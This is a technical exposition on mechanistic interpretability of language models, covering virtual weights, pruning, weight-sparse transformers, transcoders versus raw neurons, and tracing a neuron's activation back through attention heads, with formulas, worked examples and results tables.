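ERA and TWERA measure activity inside the model, not whether a connection affects the model's output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a model small enough for the calculation to be practical. The model is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, trained on English text and code. It has no normalisation or biases, so the product of the matrices along a path is an exact weight.

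The authors replaced the neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and computed the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits (the scores the model gives to each possible next token). These weights form six families. Two run from tokens or positions, one to logits and the other to features. Two more make the same connections through an attention head's OV circuit. The fifth runs from features to logits, and the sixth consists of the QK weights that determine attention. The model has about 2.9 million parameters and about 331 million virtual weights.

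They scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions: an estimate of the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. A weight with negative helpfulness makes predictions worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, which the model gives probability p,

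```
effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[ s² · p(1 − p) ]
helpfulness   = E[ log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + s·w · 1(next token is j) ]
```

A large weight can have little effect because of the factor p(1 − p). Raising the score of a very unlikely token hardly changes the prediction, so for the same weight and source activation, effectiveness is about 160 times higher when token j has a probability of 0.2 than when it has a probability of 0.001.

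In the formula for helpfulness, the logarithm is always negative if w is positive, because promoting token j takes probability away from all other tokens. The weight improves the prediction only where j is the next token, so a positive weight to a token that never comes next can only make predictions worse.

One example of such a weight comes from the model's completion of "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter whose name appears in the capitalised titles of some academic papers. After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E". The current token and its position add most to the score for " Mrs", attention adds most to "ely", and the MLP adds most to "ATION". All three give "E" a fairly high score, and its total is the highest.

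The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The effectiveness of this weight is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths push "utions" down, and its helpfulness is negative. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capitals. Since the weight to "utions" connects a token to a token, it cannot be an artefact of a badly trained transcoder.

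Large weights can also be useful. One feature in the same model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which are helpful, are on the East Asian full stop and on bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as " European". Sorting by effectiveness barely changes the top of the list. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are on tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

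These examples concern what tokens and features promote in the output. Weights into features matter more for explaining what a unit responds to. They are generally less effective, but their size, effectiveness and helpfulness are related in the same way. Size can mislead here too, since the newline token has only a small positive weight into a feature that fires on newlines. The paper scores a weight into a feature by calculating how much the feature's activation would change without it and how much that change would affect the logits. This includes cases where an input keeps a feature off. In the invented example above, removing D would turn the target on at 50 positions and removing B would change nothing, so this method would distinguish the two sources that ERA and TWERA both score as zero.

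However, effectiveness measures an input's effect on the model's output, so an input that reliably turns a neuron on will score low if the neuron has little effect on the next token. The change in the neuron's activation is more relevant than the change in the logits for describing what makes it fire.

### How many weights have to be kept?

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the probability the model gives to the correct next token fell by about 1% on (geometric) average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Removing weights by size alone raised the loss much more at every percentage removed. The model keeps the transcoder's reconstruction error as a separate correction throughout, so these figures do not include any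 loss added by replacing the neurons with features.

Removing 70% of the weights leaves about 99 million, far more than anyone could read. Keeping only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, raises the loss sharply.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, tested on a billion tokens, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Chance alone would give a figure near half if most weights had no real effect, but tens of percent were still helpful after excluding weights whose average helpfulness did not differ significantly from zero. The total effect of the helpful weights in the sample was about 13 times as large as that of the harmful ones. An estimated 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. But 2.43% of 331 million is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

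Turner and colleagues conclude that a better score would not help much, since even perfect knowledge of which weights help would leave too many weights. They suspect that describing the model requires a different set of units. Units such as languages or parts of speech, for example, might need far fewer connections to express the same computation than individual tokens and features do. They haven't shown that such a set exists. The model is tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

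Their estimate of helpfulness removes one weight at a time, which can mislead when weights cancel or duplicate each other. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learns a ranking by testing whole sets of weights together. On a version of the toy model from Olah and colleagues, keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, because it left out the harmful ones. Simpler rankings, such as by size or by how often two units are active together, sorted the weights less well. Better rankings than those Turner and colleagues tried may therefore exist, but a result on a toy model doesn't show how many weights a language model would need.

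### Training models with fewer weights

Another response is to train a model with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Sparsity gives individual dimensions of the residual stream a meaning that they lack in an ordinary model. If a neuron can read only a few dimensions, training favours storing a concept in one or two dimensions over spreading it across the whole residual stream.

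In one of these models, two raw neurons in the first MLP layer help close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One is active on both single and double opening quotes, and the other is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head later uses the first to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, which an analyst could inspect in full, and the circuit uses nine. A circuit that detects nested lists is harder to read, because its six main channels have 283 connections.

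Gao and colleagues found circuits for 20 simple coding tasks by learning which units they could hold at their average value without losing much accuracy. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss. Performance dropped severely when they removed a circuit's units and kept everything else.

They also predicted from the nested-list circuit that a very long list would make the model close a nested list incorrectly, because the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and a long list would dilute it. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the pruning results because it comes from running the complete model on new inputs.

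Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of frontier models. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two, but they describe these results as preliminary.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple English stories. For two of three tasks, he reproduced the main result that sparse models had smaller circuits that looked interpretable. However, he also found that the circuits often worked differently from the full models.

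In one test, he used the pruning method to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about ten units.

In a circuit for the ordinary task, an attention head attended evenly to the text, whereas in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name. The circuit didn't need that attention pattern because the units it kept carried almost nothing from tokens other than the name. Some units also changed meaning, such as one that was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model.

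Drori also pruned one model 100 times on sentences with a man and a woman, where the task was to choose "him" or "her" for the first person mentioned. A circuit can solve this by using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two strategies give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in such sentences, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero.

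Drori's conclusion is limited to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. He also set the removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though much larger ones. Gao and colleagues say their own test of faithfulness is imperfect. Someone studying a single neuron can partly avoid the problem, because the neuron's few non-zero input weights are exact and one can study all of them in the full model without pruning.

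Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for single MLP weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python rule describing those places. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of all positions, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

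| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. In the dense models, almost none of the apparent explanations survived repeated testing. This is unsurprising because the residual stream in those models has no privileged basis. The sparse models did better, but most of their weights still failed the tests, which may be partly because the rules could describe only patterns in nearby tokens. The rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the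 same.

One success is a raw neuron in the Python model that fires mainly on numbers. It has nine non-zero input weights, and the method found a separate rule for each. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The description "fires on numbers" would miss this difference. The rules describe when each weight matters but don't explain what it computes.

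### What a ranked list of weights can support

A high rank in a list of virtual weights supports the claim that an earlier component, when active, will push the neuron up or down along the direct path by a known amount, apart from the scale of the normalisation. The list doesn't show whether the component is ever active when the neuron is close to firing, so it can't establish that the component is a typical input. A low rank is also weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, because a source with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its activations are large.

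Ranking by ERA or TWERA adds evidence about which components are active together on a particular corpus, but it misses inhibitors and favours sources that are always active. Either list can reasonably supply candidates for tests that change the source and measure the target, such as the perturbation experiments of Ameisen and colleagues, but none of these rankings can replace such a test.

Interference is much less of a problem on a single text, because most features are inactive and an inactive source contributes zero, whatever its weight. According to Olah and colleagues, this was the main reason their group at Anthropic turned to tracing activations one text at a time.

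## How is a neuron's activation on one text traced back through attention?

The weights alone don't determine how much a head takes from each position, but with frozen attention an analyst records those amounts on one text and treats them as constants. If the analyst also holds the divisors in the normalisation layers constant, everything between a source position and a neuron is linear, apart from any MLPs on the way. The part of the neuron's pre-activation that arrives through attention is then a sum with one term for each head h and each source position s:

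```
contribution(h,s) = (1/scale) × A_h(t,s) × ( r_h · n_h(s) )
r_h               = W_OV,hᵀ w
```

Here w is the neuron's input weights, n_h(s) is the normalised residual stream that the head reads at position s, and A_h(t,s) is the head's attention weight from the neuron's position t to s. The vector r_h is w mapped back through the head's OV circuit. It is the same for every text and gives the direction at the source position that raises the neuron's input when the head attends there.

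A neuron in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, counting layers from 0, can receive input through 108 heads, so at the 38th token of a text it has 108 × 38 = 4,104 such terms.

In an example with invented numbers, a neuron separates British from American contexts, and a head divides its attention between "Scotland" and "Texas". The worth of a source position s is the product r_h · n_h(s) divided by the scale.

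| Source | Worth | Attention weight | Contribution | Attention weight, reversed | Contribution, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Texas | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | 2.2 | | −0.2 |

The head raises the neuron's input in one case and lowers it in the other, even though the model's weights and both source vectors are the same. Changing the current token alone could reverse the effect, because it helps determine where the head attends.

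The sum is exact for the text where the analyst recorded the attention, but it doesn't predict what a small change to the text would do. With frozen attention, deleting "Texas" removes its contribution of −0.2 and leaves 2.4. In the real model, the attention weights must still sum to one, so if "Scotland" is the only other position with any weight, it gets all the attention and the head contributes 3.

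### Following a contribution further back

Above the first layer, the worth of a position comes from the whole stream there, which is itself a sum and can be split again. Suppose that the embedding of "Scotland" accounts for 1.2 of its worth of 3 and that an earlier transcoder feature accounts for the other 1.8. Leaving out the scales, that feature's contribution to the neuron through the head is

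```
contribution(i,h,s) = z_i(s) × A_h(t,s) × ( dec_i · r_h )
```

where z_i(s) is the feature's activation at position s and dec_i is its decoder vector. If the activation is 2 and the product dec_i · r_h is 0.9, the feature contributes 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44. On another text, with an activation of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.1, the same feature would contribute only 0.045 through the same connection of 0.9.

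Dunefsky and colleagues built their 2024 method around this separation. They call the activation and the attention weight input-dependent, and the product of the fixed vectors input-invariant. This product is a virtual weight that runs through a head's OV circuit. Multiplying r_h by every token embedding also shows which tokens would raise the target most if this head attended to them.

This method uses transcoders because, with an ordinary MLP between two features, the earlier feature's effect on the later one can't be split into a fixed factor and one that depends on the text. The effect passes through many neurons, and the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity changes with the text. In a transcoder, every route through the MLP goes through a feature. Since ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, the contributions to an active feature add up to its activation, apart from a constant bias.

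The tracing is recursive. At each step the analyst has a vector f′, which at the start is the encoder vector of the target feature, or w for a raw neuron. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the text and record all activations and attention patterns.
2. Compute how much each earlier feature at the same position, each head at each source position, and the token embedding contribute to f′.
3. Keep the few largest contributions.
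4. Replace f′ with a new vector for each contribution kept, and repeat from step 2.

The new vector depends on what made the contribution:

```
head h reading position s:   f = A_h(t,s) × W_OV,hᵀ f′
earlier feature i:           f = (f′ · dec_i) × enc_i
```

Here enc_i is the feature's encoder vector. In both cases, the product of f with the stream that the head or feature read equals the contribution just found, apart from biases. The next round therefore divides this contribution among even earlier components. To account for normalisation, Dunefsky and colleagues multiply each vector by a constant, which they estimate from the length of the stream vector before and after the normalisation step. Finally, they merge the paths into one graph, counting shared sections only once.

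Because the search keeps only the largest contributions at each step, it can miss an input that reaches the target through many small routes.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues use nearly the same calculation, but they compute the connection between two features by summing over the residual stream and every route through attention heads, with attention frozen. Their graphs show which earlier feature contributed and at which position, but not which head carried the signal. To make the totals match the original model exactly, they add an error node wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce the MLP's output. The trace stops at these nodes because they have no inputs.

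### Identifying a feature without seeing its texts

Dunefsky and colleagues tested their method on nine transcoder features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small without looking at the texts that activated them. They could compute activations and trace circuits on a text, but refer to its tokens only by position. They could also use anything derived from weights alone, such as the list of tokens that best match a feature's encoder. They set these rules so that the texts would not suggest an explanation that the circuit would then seem to confirm.

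One of these was feature 355, which had an activation of 11.91 at position 37 of the text chosen for tracing. Two layer-0 features at the same position contributed strongly to that activation. The tokens that best matched their encoders were variants of the semicolon, so the token at position 37 was probably a semicolon.

The other contributions came through attention. A feature at position 36 matched years such as 1973 and 1966, and one at position 31 matched an opening parenthesis. A layer-6 feature at position 35 had its strongest layer-0 connections to features for surname tokens such as "kowski" and "Burnett". From these features, the researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons inside academic citations. They then read the texts. The one they had traced contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other top texts also fit the guess.

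Position 35 was initially taken to be part of a surname, but it must be the comma between "Poeck" and the year, because the trace put "P" at position 32 and "ck" at position 34, and the year is at position 36. An earlier attention head had moved the surname information into the residual stream at the comma. The trace correctly found the kind of information that reached the feature, but assuming that this information came from the token at that position gave the wrong word.

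On a second text, the trace again led back to a semicolon, a year and an opening parenthesis. The year reached the feature through head 9 of layer 2, whereas on the first text it had come through head 6 of layer 5. A description of the feature's inputs that named the head from the first text would therefore not fit the second text.

Dunefsky and colleagues count five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One success was a correct prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. They judged the matches themselves, and all nine features come from one layer of one small model, so the result shows that the method can work but doesn't give a reliable success rate.

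One failure was feature 479, which got most of its input from earlier tokens through attention. On three texts, the traces pointed to words such as "estimated", "total" and "with", so the authors guessed that the feature fires on phrases like "with a total estimated". Some of the strongest examples fit this guess, but many weaker ones were quite different. The authors note that the information a head passes on was often harder to interpret than the input from the current token. In the other failure, they expected a feature to fire on "biology" as a subject of study, but it also fired on psychology, economics and other subjects.

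Transcoder error was a problem even for some of the more successful guesses. Two short citations, one with a comma after the name and one without, both gave feature 355 an activation of about 12 in the original model. With transcoders in place of all the earlier MLPs, the activation fell to about 4.9. Another feature fires on "caught" as a participle, which the authors had guessed would respond to past-tense synonyms of "catch":

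| Prompt | Activation in the original model | Activation with transcoders for all earlier MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| He was caught | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| He caught the ball | 0.81 | 9.00 |

In the original model, the feature barely responds to the finite verb. With the transcoders, it responds to the finite verb more than half as strongly as to the participle, so an explanation based on the transcoders would miss much of the role of "was". A later search for that role found a route from "was" through a head in layer 1, but the route's contributions were mild.

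### The case for learned features

Tracing through raw neurons avoids this error, but a neuron in the trace may be hard to name, and many neurons are active at once.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared tracing a single prompt with computing connections from the weights alone, using prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. They first traced one prompt and found that head 1 of layer 9 supplied the main layer-10 features. Then they used only the weights to compute which layer-0 features connect most strongly to those layer-10 features through that head. The top matches included features for two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The trace identified the head, and the weights showed what that head was likely to pass on in other prompts.

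They then kept only the layer-10 units whose activations varied most over 100 such prompts and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it promoted all the years about equally. Variation across prompts is a crude way to choose units, since a unit can vary a lot without helping the model give the right answer.

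In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders, ordinary per-layer transcoders and raw neurons on their 18-layer model. They made the neurons sparse by setting activations below a threshold to zero, and tried a range of thresholds. Both kinds of transcoder gave a much better combination of accuracy, sparsity and automated interpretability scores than the neurons did, and cross-layer transcoders were the best.

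Even so, when the best cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features, replaced all of the model's MLPs, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded easy cases, where the original was more than 80% confident.

They also compared the graphs by path length and replacement score. A path runs from a token embedding through a series of features to the output, and shorter paths are easier to follow. In one example, the average path length was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced to the tokens without passing through an error node. In another example, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with the per-layer transcoders. For the graphs made from neurons, they chose the threshold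 at which the neurons scored about as well on interpretability as the features of their smallest transcoders.

Shorter paths are not always better for explaining a particular neuron. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in sequence, while the cross-layer transcoder had only features in layer 1. The longer path also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one left out. If the original model also works through these steps, the shorter path omits some of the actual inputs to units in the middle layers, a risk Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

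The threshold also puts neurons at a disadvantage, because a graph that includes every neuron has no reconstruction error until the method sets the smaller activations to zero. The comparison shows that a few strongly active neurons are a poor substitute for an MLP, but not that a trace should avoid neurons.

### Tracing circuits through raw neurons

Arora and colleagues object that this comparison left out the simplest alternative, running the same tracing method on all the neurons without a threshold. They did this for Llama 3.1 8B, whose gated neurons need an extra rule because each one multiplies two sums.

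Llama's nonlinearity multiplies the gate pre-activation by a factor between 0 and 1, which itself depends on the gate. Arora and colleagues treat this factor as a constant c, just as they do the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. The activation is then c × gate × up, where gate and up are the neuron's two pre-activations. If a source contributes x_gate to the gate and x_up to the up value, its share of the activation is

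```
share = ½ × c × ( x_gate × up  +  gate × x_up )
```

Without the factor of one half, the shares would add up to twice the activation, because the product would be counted once through the gate and again through up. Suppose the gate is 4, up is 2 and c is 1, so the activation is 8. Source X contributes 3 to the gate and nothing to up, and source Y contributes 1 to the gate and 2 to up. X gets ½ × (3 × 2) = 3, and Y gets ½ × (1 × 2 + 4 × 2) = 5, which add up to 8.

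These shares don't equal the effect of removing a source. With c held at 1, removing X leaves 1 × 2 = 2, a drop of 6. Removing Y makes the up value zero, so the activation drops by 8, to zero. In a gated neuron, then, a source can have a share of only 5 out of 8 even though the neuron would not fire without it.

To find a circuit, Arora and colleagues first score how much each neuron contributes to the model's preference for one word over another:

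```
attribution(v) = ( v(x) − v(x′) ) × ∂m/∂v
```

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on a sentence, v(x′) is its activation on a version with the grammatical number changed, and m is the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. The derivative uses the frozen version of the model, so one backward pass is enough to score every neuron.

They tested this on four kinds of subject-verb agreement:

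| Sentence so far | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| The parents | are |
| The athlete that the managers | like |
| The athlete that the managers like | does |
| The secretaries near the cars | have |

For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select the neurons and another 40 to test them. They first held every neuron except the highest-scoring ones at its average activation and measured how much of the preference remained. Then they held only the highest-scoring neurons at their averages, which should destroy the preference if the selection includes every important neuron. On average over the four tasks, a set of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests.

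The size of a neuron circuit depended on how its neurons were chosen. With integrated gradients, a standard method that averages the derivative over several steps between the two sentences, a circuit needed somewhat more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. The frozen rule closed this gap. The choice of unit also mattered. Circuits built from the entries of the MLP's output vector were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons inside the MLP. Some earlier work had treated these output entries as neurons, even though they have no privileged basis. The poor reputation of neurons for circuit tracing therefore comes partly from the choice of unit and selection method.

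The count of 200 covers only neurons. All the attention heads keep running, so the tests don't show how many of them the circuit needs. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep roughly 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the preference. They computed these as direct connections, blocking the routes through MLPs in between. Direct connections worked better than ones that included those routes, which supports tracing one step at a time.

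They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For Dallas, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, sorted them by hand into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the most likely answer. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the 50 questions.

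These interventions are better evidence than the descriptions because they come from changing the original model and observing what it does. But Arora and colleagues chose the groups by hand and showed the result for one selected factor per group. The interventions also test the neurons' effect on the answer, whereas testing a claim about a neuron's inputs requires changing those inputs and measuring the neuron's activation. The test of connections on agreement comes closest, but it measures only the combined effect of many connections on the output.

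### How many features are really neurons?

In 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons directly. They count a feature as a match for a neuron if its encoder is similar to one of the neuron's two effective input directions and its decoder is similar to the neuron's output weights. Both cosine similarities must be above the same threshold, which is 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis. Two random vectors with thousands of entries would have a cosine similarity close to 0, so a match on both sides is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

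These are some of their results at the lower threshold, for a layer two thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Features in the transcoder | Features that match a neuron | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
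| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

On average, matching features fire more than ten times as often as the others, so they make up a much larger share of activations than of features. The percentage of features that match depends on the number of features in the transcoder, as the two Llama rows show. This also helps explain why the percentage rises across the Gemma models, since the larger ones have more neurons but transcoders of the same size.

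The matches also appear in traced circuits (attribution graphs). In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder tested except one, where they make up about 38%. In early layers, they make up at most a third of the nodes, and a smaller share after pruning to the most important nodes.

A feature that matches a neuron can still have different inputs. At a similarity of 0.7, only about half of the feature's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the neuron's direction. An earlier component that lines up with the other half could be a large input to the feature and have no effect on the neuron. Tracing a matching feature is therefore a good way to form hypotheses about the neuron, but finding the neuron's own inputs requires tracing from its own weights.

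Shabalin and Piotrowski also asked whether the features that don't match a neuron represent something the MLP computes. They trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of these matched neurons. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, of which 10,500 matched neurons. Most of the features that didn't match neurons therefore depended on the random starting weights.

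A further test compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input, using the matrix of derivatives for each. In layer 22, the similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The matching features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Because the derivatives determine how a tracing method divides credit among inputs, a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs fairly well and still give misleading information about which inputs produced them.

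A transcoder feature that matches no single neuron can help an analyst separate one of a neuron's meanings from the rest before tracing it. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder forms several clearer features, including some for red, by combining two to four neurons into each. On the texts where one of these features is active, the activations of a neuron it combines form a distinct cluster.

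### Choosing what to trace

The results of Ameisen and colleagues and Arora and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups ran different tests. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with thresholded neurons in Anthropic's own model, and scored how well the units reproduced the MLPs and how readable the units were. Arora and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with all the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, and scored how few units were enough to control a choice between two verb forms. Neurons can be as good as features for locating a computation and still be harder to describe. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

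Shabalin and Piotrowski show that the comparison between neurons and transcoders depends on the measure. On Gemma 3 4B, they confirmed that a small number of strongly active neurons is worse than a transcoder at reproducing the MLP's output vector and at preserving the model's predictions. They then trained one linear map to correct the neurons' output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the predictions better than the transcoders did, but were still worse at reproducing the output vector. The same happened in other models. But in attribution graphs, some transcoders still had better replacement scores than neurons when only 10 to 100 units were active per token.

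This is fairly strong evidence that transcoders aren't necessary, at least in the later layers of ordinary (dense) models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It doesn't settle whether they are needed in early layers, where few features match neurons, or in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their MLP units on each token. All 13 transcoders in the main comparison were trained on dense models, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe their work on mixture-of-experts models as preliminary.

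To find what drives a particular neuron, the trace should start from that neuron's own input weights. The earlier units can be neurons or transcoder features, because the formula for a contribution through a head works with either a neuron's output weights or a feature's decoder. In late layers, neurons are a reasonable default, since they add no reconstruction error and much of a transcoder's activity duplicates them. In early layers, features may be easier to name, but the analyst should report how much of the neuron's input comes from error nodes. If that share is large, the named features explain only a small part of why the neuron fired.

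## Can the weights predict how a neuron responds to the surrounding text?

Frozen attention explains a neuron's activation on one text, after the model has run on it. Predicting the neuron's response to a text before the model runs on it is harder. An analyst can use the weights to compute the first-layer attention score for any pair of tokens, but the softmax denominator, the sum that softmax divides by, changes with each text.

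Gibson found that in some heads the softmax denominator changes so little that he could measure it once and reuse it. He worked with raw neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where the heads take only embeddings as input. For six of the layer's twelve heads, he could then list the words elsewhere in a text that raise or lower a given neuron's activation. The other heads need a different analysis, especially those that attend only to the last few tokens.

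### Separating position from content

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so without LayerNorm, a head's score for position s would be a sum of two terms, one for the token there and one for the position. LayerNorm prevents this because it divides the sum of the two vectors by a length that depends on both vectors.

Gibson restores the split with an approximation. He calculates the token's part using the length the sum would have if the token were at the current position t. This is nearly correct for nearby tokens, because the position vectors change slowly along the text and are almost at right angles to the token embeddings. He calculates the position's part using a typical length, which is less accurate because the true length varies by about 20% either way from token to token. To reduce this error, he includes only the difference between the position vectors at s and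 t in the position's part and moves the rest into the token's part. The errors are then smallest close to the current token, where most first-layer heads put most of their attention.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns a sum of two parts into a product of two factors:

```
A(t,s) ≈ K(t,s) × c(x_s) / D
D      = Σ_r K(t,r) × c(x_r)
```

K(t,s) is the positional kernel, the share of attention the head would give position s if every token in the text were the same. These shares sum to one. The content factor c(x_s) measures how strongly the head favours the token x_s, given the current token and its position. D is the rescaled softmax denominator, a weighted average of the content factors in the text.

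Suppose a head's kernel gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tokens there have content factors of 1, 2 and 1. The products are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Their sum, D, is 1.3, and dividing each product by D gives attention weights of 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. The middle token gets the most attention, although the first position has the largest kernel weight.

Gibson checked the approximation by comparing the reconstructed attention patterns with the real ones on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. In the six heads he later used, the reconstruction typically placed about 5% of the attention on the wrong positions.

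The kernels in the first layer have three shapes. Some heads spread their attention broadly, with a slow decline towards older tokens. Others concentrate on the last few positions, and a third group weights the whole text about equally. The kernels mostly keep their shape as the current position changes, and they depend only weakly on the current token. An analyst can therefore describe a head as broad or short-range without specifying the current token.

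### Why some denominators barely change

Since D is an average, it should be steadier when more tokens contribute to it. If the surrounding tokens were independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the current token stayed the same, the variance of D would be

```
Var(D) = Var(c) × Σ_s K(t,s)²
```

where the sum leaves out the current position. For a kernel that spreads its weight evenly over m tokens, the sum of squares is 1/m:

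| Tokens sharing the attention evenly | Sum of squared kernel weights | Standard deviation of D, relative to that of c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A kernel that declines smoothly can be as steady as a flat one. If its weights shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 tokens, their squares again sum to about 0.01.

Gibson applies Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to limit how likely a random quantity is to fall far from its mean. For example, if the content factors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and attention is spread over 100 tokens, D has a variance of 0.0025. The chance that D differs from its mean by 0.2 or more is then at most 0.0025 / 0.2², or about 6%. If attention is spread over two tokens, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

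The variance of the denominator D also depends on the content factors, so a broad kernel isn't enough to keep D stable. If a head gave a few rare words content factors in the hundreds and most other words much smaller ones, D would jump whenever one of the rare words appeared. The heads with stable denominators have broad kernels and content factors that vary fairly little from word to word.

Words in real text are not drawn independently. An article about whales will repeat "whale", and a list of names will have few verbs, so the formula probably makes D look steadier than it is. Gibson uses the formula to explain which heads should be stable and relies on measurements for the rest.

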